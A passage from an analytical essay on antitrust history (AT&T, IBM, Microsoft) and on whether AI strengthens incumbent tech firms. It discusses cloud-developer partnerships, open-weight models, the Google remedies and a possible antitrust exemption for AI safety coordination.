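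The critics have a stronger argument when they say, as Stapp and Melugin both do, that the case raised prices. IBM could look less like a monopolist by losing market share, and charging more was one way to lose it. Stapp cites the law professor Richard Epstein, who says that IBM's share fell from about 50% in 1969 to 37% in 1982, and that the company cut its prices only after the case ended. If Epstein is right, IBM's customers paid more because of the lawsuit, and O'Mara should count that against it. But higher prices at IBM would also have made it easier for competitors to win customers, so the critics can't easily claim that the suit made IBM give up part of its market but did nothing for other firms.

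### Whether the Microsoft case made room for Google

Stapp rejects Warren's claim that the Microsoft case helped clear a path for Google. He quotes the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who wrote that Google "would have emerged with or without antitrust action". In 2000 Microsoft sold advertisements alongside web searches through a product called Keywords, but closed it after two months, partly because executives feared it would take revenue from its other businesses. Steve Ballmer, who ran Microsoft in the early 2000s, later said the company had been so focused on Windows then that it couldn't move talented staff to phones.

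Langlois gives a similar explanation for the browser. Microsoft put Internet Explorer under the managers of its older products, who treated it as an accessory to Windows. He also thinks a company cowed by antitrust would hardly have bought the phone maker Nokia. But Microsoft made that purchase more than a decade after the settlement, so it is weak evidence of how cautious the company was when Google was small.

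These examples explain why Microsoft didn't build its own version of Google, but not why it didn't obstruct Google, which is where the lawsuit was most likely to matter. Internet Explorer dominated the browser market, and Microsoft could have used it to steer people away from Google's site. Langlois himself says Gates thought antitrust affected everything the company did afterwards. So Warren may be right, but showing it would take evidence like Marshall's legal advice to IBM, such as a record that Microsoft considered a move against Google and dropped it because of the case.

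Timing could help separate a lawsuit's effects from those of ordinary competition. A company holding back because of a lawsuit should become bolder once the pressure lifts, as IBM apparently did with its prices. Researchers could also look at similar companies that the government left alone. If those companies missed new technologies just as often, Stapp's explanation would be enough. Neither approach is as good as the comparison of AT&T's patents, because there was only one IBM and one Microsoft.

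Stapp also blames the Microsoft case for years of weak competition among browsers, which is odd because the lawsuit was against the company that was dominating the browser market. Those years suggest that the settlement was too weak to help Netscape, which is different from saying that the government should never have sued.

### Whether antitrust weakened American firms

Langlois's broader objection is that the United States habitually undermines its most successful companies while other countries subsidise theirs. He thinks antitrust usually does little good and can do serious harm. When the law makes agreements between companies risky, companies have a reason to do more of the work themselves. For example, the 1956 decree made IBM license its patents, but IBM could still keep its technology from others by using it only in its own machines. In 1965 General Motors merged the assembly plants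 of its separate car brands, partly to make the company harder to break up. Langlois says some of those plants became among the worst-run in the industry.

His most troubling example for O'Mara's argument is RCA, the electronics company. A 1958 consent decree required RCA to license a pool of its patents to American firms for free, so RCA looked for royalties abroad. By 1960 about 80% of its royalty income came from Japan, where as many as 82 electronics firms eventually licensed its patents. O'Mara uses AT&T to answer companies that warn regulation would help China, but RCA's experience suggests that compulsory licensing can help foreign competitors, at least when it covers only domestic firms.

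Langlois may be less sceptical that antitrust did harm than that it did good. He accepts that General Motors reorganised its factories out of fear of antitrust, but when IBM or Microsoft held back, he looks first for another explanation. Most of the world's most valuable companies are American, but this doesn't settle the argument, because Langlois sees them as successes that antitrust puts at risk, while Wu thinks antitrust helped to produce them.

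Moschella takes a more moderate position than Stapp or Melugin. He opposes breakups but thinks narrower measures did good, such as making AT&T connect other companies' telephones and getting Microsoft to treat computer makers more evenly. This is close to O'Mara's preference for rules over breakups. But AT&T had been under connection rules like these for more than a decade before 1984, and Watzinger and Schnitzer found that the breakup increased innovation beyond what those rules had achieved.

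## Whether AI strengthens the firms that already dominate

AT&T, IBM and Microsoft all lost ground when a new technology arrived, whether or not the lawsuits contributed much. O'Mara thinks AI may break this pattern. Her March 2024 essay in Project Syndicate, an international opinion site, is titled "Big Tech, But Bigger". It opens with a November 1991 issue of Time magazine about California's faltering economy, and compares the AI boom with the technology industry's recovery soon afterwards, when the internet opened to business. According to the summary printed with the essay, the internet "fundamentally disrupted the technology industry", whereas AI "promises to make Big Tech stronger than ever". Economists call this entrenchment, meaning that a new technology strengthens the incumbents, the firms that were already dominant, instead of replacing them.

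The dot-com and AI booms started differently. O'Mara told Scholars Strategy Network that the internet companies of the 1990s were Davids in a world of Goliaths such as the big telephone companies. Streitfeld points out in *Why the AI boom is different to the dot-com boom* that more than 2,200 of them sold shares to the public between 1996 and 2001, whereas companies already worth trillions of dollars finance and control much of AI.

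But the internet removed fewer giants than the essay's summary implies. Streitfeld lists Cisco, Microsoft and Intel as the most valuable companies of the dot-com era, and Microsoft and Intel were well established before the web existed. Microsoft and Apple are still part of Big Tech. The internet mostly added Google, Amazon and Facebook to the top of the industry. A fair test of O'Mara's forecast is therefore whether AI lets newcomers join the giants, which could easily survive either way.

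She has also become more worried about the industry's political power. In KQED's *The Broligarchy Pt 2*, a podcast from April 2025, she noted that it was unusual for technology executives to be on the platform at President Trump's inauguration. She said John Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie did not attend William McKinley's. She thinks the Biden administration's antitrust cases and support for unions helped push some of these executives towards the Republicans, as did ideology and resentment. She said innovation would suffer if "all the power just resides in the hands of a few companies".

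O'Mara was defending antitrust in general there and did not apply the point to AI. She also said there would be no silicon in Silicon Valley if the Justice Department hadn't made AT&T license the transistor. That overstates the evidence, because the transistor was already spreading under AT&T's own licences before the 1956 decree.

### How incumbents could gain from AI

O'Mara explained the forecast most clearly in Marketplace's *Will DeepSeek disrupt American AI's first-mover advantage?* (2025). The interviewer asked whether OpenAI and Anthropic, young companies that were early to sell AI chatbots, might fade as Netscape had. O'Mara answered that their position was different because they had needed the large platforms' capital. She said only the largest companies had the money and data centres to develop the most advanced models.

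The main expense is compute, the chips and data centres needed to train and run AI models. According to Observatory's *How the Rise of Generative AI Rewrote the Rules for Tech Startups*, an excerpt from a book by the journalist Gary Rivlin, a start-up needs millions of dollars' worth to train one large model, and eventually billions if the model becomes popular. Ordinary software costs almost nothing to copy once written, but an AI model uses computing power every time it answers a question. A successful start-up therefore needs more money to serve its customers, often before it makes a profit. Engineers are expensive too. Start-ups used to offer modest salaries and a share of the company, but people with AI experience could get shares as well as large signing bonuses and salaries above $1 million.

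Venture capital could cover some of this. AI companies received 62% of North American start-up funding in the last quarter of 2024, according to Fortune (2025), but few investors could afford the largest deals, and those that could were often the cloud companies that rent out the computers. Suppose a cloud company invests $1 billion in an AI developer, which spends $600 million of it on the investor's cloud service. The investor gets a stake in the developer, as a venture capitalist would, but it also gets $600 million in sales, although it still has to pay for the computers.

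The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, studied three arrangements of this general kind. Its staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. The three involved more than $20 billion in investment, according to the FTC, along with substantial benefits other than money. All three cloud companies also develop their own AI models, so each was funding a competitor.

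According to the FTC, the cloud companies received shares, rights to part of the developers' revenue, rights to be consulted, and some rights of control and exclusivity. An exclusivity clause, for example, could stop a developer from renting computers from another supplier, even at a better price. The FTC staff also warned that the partnerships might affect other companies' access to computing and engineers. They did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, so their report describes how incumbents might gain market power but does not establish that they had abused it.

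O'Mara points to the dominant firms' capital and data centres, and to the first movers' need for their money. Other writers add distribution. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, argues that incumbents can use their control of computing, data, models and the channels to customers to hold back competitors. Microsoft can add an AI assistant to Word, and Google can put one above its search results, while a start-up has to persuade people to try something new. Microsoft used Windows to promote its browser in a similar way. *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), by the Washington think tank Brookings, makes a similar but broader charge that Big Tech grew on the open internet, built closed businesses on top of it and now wants to do the same with AI.

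Distribution is probably the weakest of these explanations. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, attracted tens of millions of users without coming preinstalled on anything. It is harder for a newcomer to do without the money and the computers.

Large companies also have a case that concentration pays for research. ITIF's *Tip of the Iceberg* (2025), from the industry-funded think tank where Moschella works, reports that the five largest American technology companies spent $227 billion on research and development in 2024, more than the federal government's non-defence research budget. Some of it went to long-term work that may never make money, in AI, quantum computing and chips. Bell Labs did similar work under AT&T's monopoly, but the breakup did not reduce the number of AT&T's most important patents. The giants' ability to invest this much is also why newcomers find it hard to keep up.

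### OpenAI and Anthropic

The success of OpenAI and Anthropic is the main evidence against O'Mara's forecast. Neither was an incumbent, but by late 2026 they and Google led the field, ahead of Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, which had their own models. OpenAI and Anthropic together have tens of billions of dollars in annual revenue. That doesn't mean they are profitable, but they are now too large for an incumbent to push aside easily.

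Jack Corrigan, a researcher who studied competition in AI for CSET, is more impressed by how much help they needed. In The Capitol Forum's *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition with Jack Corrigan*, he recalls that OpenAI tied itself more closely to Microsoft only months after ChatGPT became a hit. He thought that if any AI company could have succeeded alone, it was OpenAI. This is a good point about early 2023, but it is weak evidence of how dependent OpenAI is now, because a company with billions of dollars in sales has more ways to raise money and more power to bargain with suppliers.

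The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says in *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* that these partnerships are moving from exclusivity towards mutual dependence. Anthropic, for instance, partners with both Amazon and Google. If one raises its prices, Anthropic can try to move work to the other, although rewriting software for different chips takes time. A cloud company that has built data centres for one huge customer also has a lot to lose if that customer leaves. The institute still thinks the biggest cloud companies have the advantage, because smaller ones such as Oracle and CoreWeave can't match their data, talent and routes to customers.

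AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* goes further and treats OpenAI's power as linked to Microsoft's monopoly. This view has some merit, since Microsoft can profit from OpenAI's growth. But it makes the claim that AI entrenches dominant firms very hard to disprove, because OpenAI's failure would count as evidence that Big Tech keeps newcomers out, and its success as evidence that Big Tech gains through its investments. A better test is whether OpenAI or Anthropic can leave a partner, or sell a product that takes the partner's customers, without losing the computing power it needs.

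AI companies might outgrow the cloud companies that invested in them, much as Microsoft began as a small supplier to IBM and became the more powerful company in personal computers. But IBM passed up a stake in Microsoft, whereas the cloud companies bought into OpenAI and Anthropic early, so they could become much richer even if their partners outgrow them. O'Mara doesn't draw this parallel, but it makes her forecast easier to assess. AI can increase the incumbents' wealth without increasing their market power, which depends on whether customers and developers have alternatives.

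O'Mara is probably right about the wealth but less clearly right about the power, because OpenAI and Anthropic have joined the leaders within a few years, and at least one of them has more than one large tech company to bargain with. It is much harder to say whether a third newcomer could do the same today. Entry cost far less when those two started, and a new company would now have to compete with them as well as with Google.

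### Cheaper models

O'Mara's own doubts about the forecast concern cost. She told Marketplace that the largest companies' spending was unsustainable, both financially and in its energy use. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just released a chatbot reportedly built for a fraction of what its American competitors spent, and O'Mara thought it pointed to "possibly another way". It reminded her of the early 1980s, when Japanese chipmakers, helped by government subsidies, took technology developed partly in the United States and undercut Silicon Valley on price. She added that every firm eventually becomes a dinosaur, but she did not say how long AI might prolong the lead of today's giants.

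DeepSeek also lets others download its models' weights, the numbers set during training. A company with the weights can run and modify the model on its own computers without asking the developer's permission. Free patents gave companies roughly the same freedom to use an invention. With the weights, a newcomer can also skip the most expensive step, training a large model from scratch.

By December 2026 the best of these open-weight models were Chinese and some months behind the leading closed ones. Moonshot, another Chinese company, releases its Kimi models with open weights. For a business that wants to sort invoices or answer customers' questions, a model a few months old may be good enough. Because that business could switch, it can refuse a price rise by OpenAI or Google, which limits their market power even if it never switches. A business that needs the best available model, for difficult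 programming or research, has fewer choices.

Open weights do less to reduce reliance on the big firms for computing power, because someone still has to run the model, and many companies will rent the machines from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. After DeepSeek's release, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, invoked the Jevons paradox, the observation that people may use more of a resource when technology makes its use more efficient. If the price of an AI answer falls by half and people ask for three times as many, spending on answers rises by 50%. Brookings, which quotes his post, expects AI to spread widely but warns that dominant companies could still absorb the innovations that follow. Cheap models could therefore weaken the companies that sell models while strengthening those that rent out computers. Google does both, so the effect on it could go either way.

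### The Google remedies

American courts have had to decide how far AI threatens an incumbent. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, mainly by paying Apple and other companies to make it their default search engine. The Justice Department wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser, but in September 2025 Mehta refused because Google had not used Chrome to impose the illegal restrictions. Instead, he banned exclusive contracts, while still allowing Google to pay to be the default, and ordered it to share some of its search data with qualified competitors.

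Mehta extended the order's ban on exclusive contracts to Gemini, Google's AI assistant, so that Google could not use the same kind of deal to dominate chatbots. But he also saw AI as a reason for restraint. People had begun to ask chatbots questions they used to type into Google, and he thought AI companies were better placed to challenge Google than traditional search companies had been for decades.

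This is close to the opposite of O'Mara's forecast. If AI mainly strengthens incumbents, a court should be cautious about relying on it as a source of competition. Later events give both views some support, because OpenAI and Anthropic have become serious competitors while Google has remained among the leaders in AI.

The data-sharing order can be compared with the 1956 AT&T decree, although O'Mara does not make the comparison herself. Both require a dominant company to share what it has built, but neither breaks the company up. The data Google must share includes parts of its index, the catalogue of web pages it searches, and records of how people use the results. If most people who search for "jaguar" click on the car company, for example, a search engine can use those clicks to learn to put that page first. A newcomer has less of this data because it has few users.

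The terms are narrower than AT&T's. Anybody could use AT&T's existing patents, while Google has to share only certain data, and only with qualified competitors. The limits are reasonable because patents are already public, whereas a record of someone's searches can reveal an illness or a debt. O'Mara's concern about how much personal information companies collect would also apply to the companies that receive the data.

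A more serious difference is that the free patents helped only in industries where AT&T did not compete, while Google's data goes to companies that compete with it for customers. The ban on exclusive contracts should help these companies reach customers, and AT&T's competitors had nothing like it in 1956. But Google can still outbid a start-up for the default position on a phone, so the data may improve a competitor's results without bringing it many users.

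The advertising case raised the question of a breakup more directly. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for the software that websites use to sell advertising space and for the exchanges where advertisers bid for it. The Justice Department asked her to make Google sell its exchange. A company that runs an auction and also represents the sellers has a reason to favour its own business, much as AT&T favoured Western Electric. Still, Brinkema did not break up Google either. At the closing arguments in November 2025 she had worried about delay, because a forced sale would probably have to wait for an appeal. Her concern was reasonable, since the AT&T breakup came more than nine years after the government filed suit.

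Both outcomes fit O'Mara's preference for conduct rules. Brookings' *Big Tech monopoly maintenance*, a podcast with former federal antitrust officials, discusses whether such rules are enough, and its title calls them a "go and sin no more" remedy. The evidence from AT&T suggests that the search order is more likely to work than conduct rules for advertising. A search company can reach users through its own website or app even if Google pays to be the default on their phones. A competing advertising exchange depends much more on Google's cooperation, because it needs access to websites that already use Google's software to sell their ad space.

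### An antitrust exemption for AI safety

Some people who worry about the dangers of AI want to relax antitrust law so that competing developers can coordinate on safety. Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed not to release a model until tests showed that it wouldn't help someone build biological weapons. A customer or a smaller developer could sue, arguing that the three had agreed to restrict supply. The companies might win by showing that the tests protected the public, but the risk of a long lawsuit could discourage them from making the agreement.

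Supporters of an antitrust exemption can point out that a company that delays a dangerous model by itself may lose customers to one that does not. Companies might all prefer to wait, but none will go first. Ordinary antitrust law is based on the idea that competition gets people better products sooner, but an earlier release may be worse when a product could seriously harm people who never bought it.

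But an agreement among the leaders could entrench them. They could choose tests that cost $50 million to run, which Google could easily afford but a start-up could not, or set conditions that no open-weight model could meet. Regular meetings about release dates would also make it easier for them to coordinate prices. There is a precedent in the 1913 AT&T settlement, after which competitors spent decades trying to get back into the telephone business.

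Congress took a more limited approach in the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984. The act kept joint research subject to antitrust law but required courts to weigh a project's benefits against its harm to competition. It also reduced the damages companies could owe if they had told the government about the project in advance. A similar law for AI could protect joint testing and the sharing of information about dangerous capabilities, while keeping agreements on prices or customers illegal.

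Agreements to delay or limit models are a harder case, because their whole purpose is to restrict output. If Congress allows them, a public agency should approve the terms and give newcomers a say. Congress could instead set the safety rules itself and apply them to everyone, as it did with cars in the 1960s. That would fit O'Mara's view of regulation better than letting the largest companies write the rules, and it would not need an antitrust exemption. The drawback is that AI models can change a good deal in the time it takes to pass a law.
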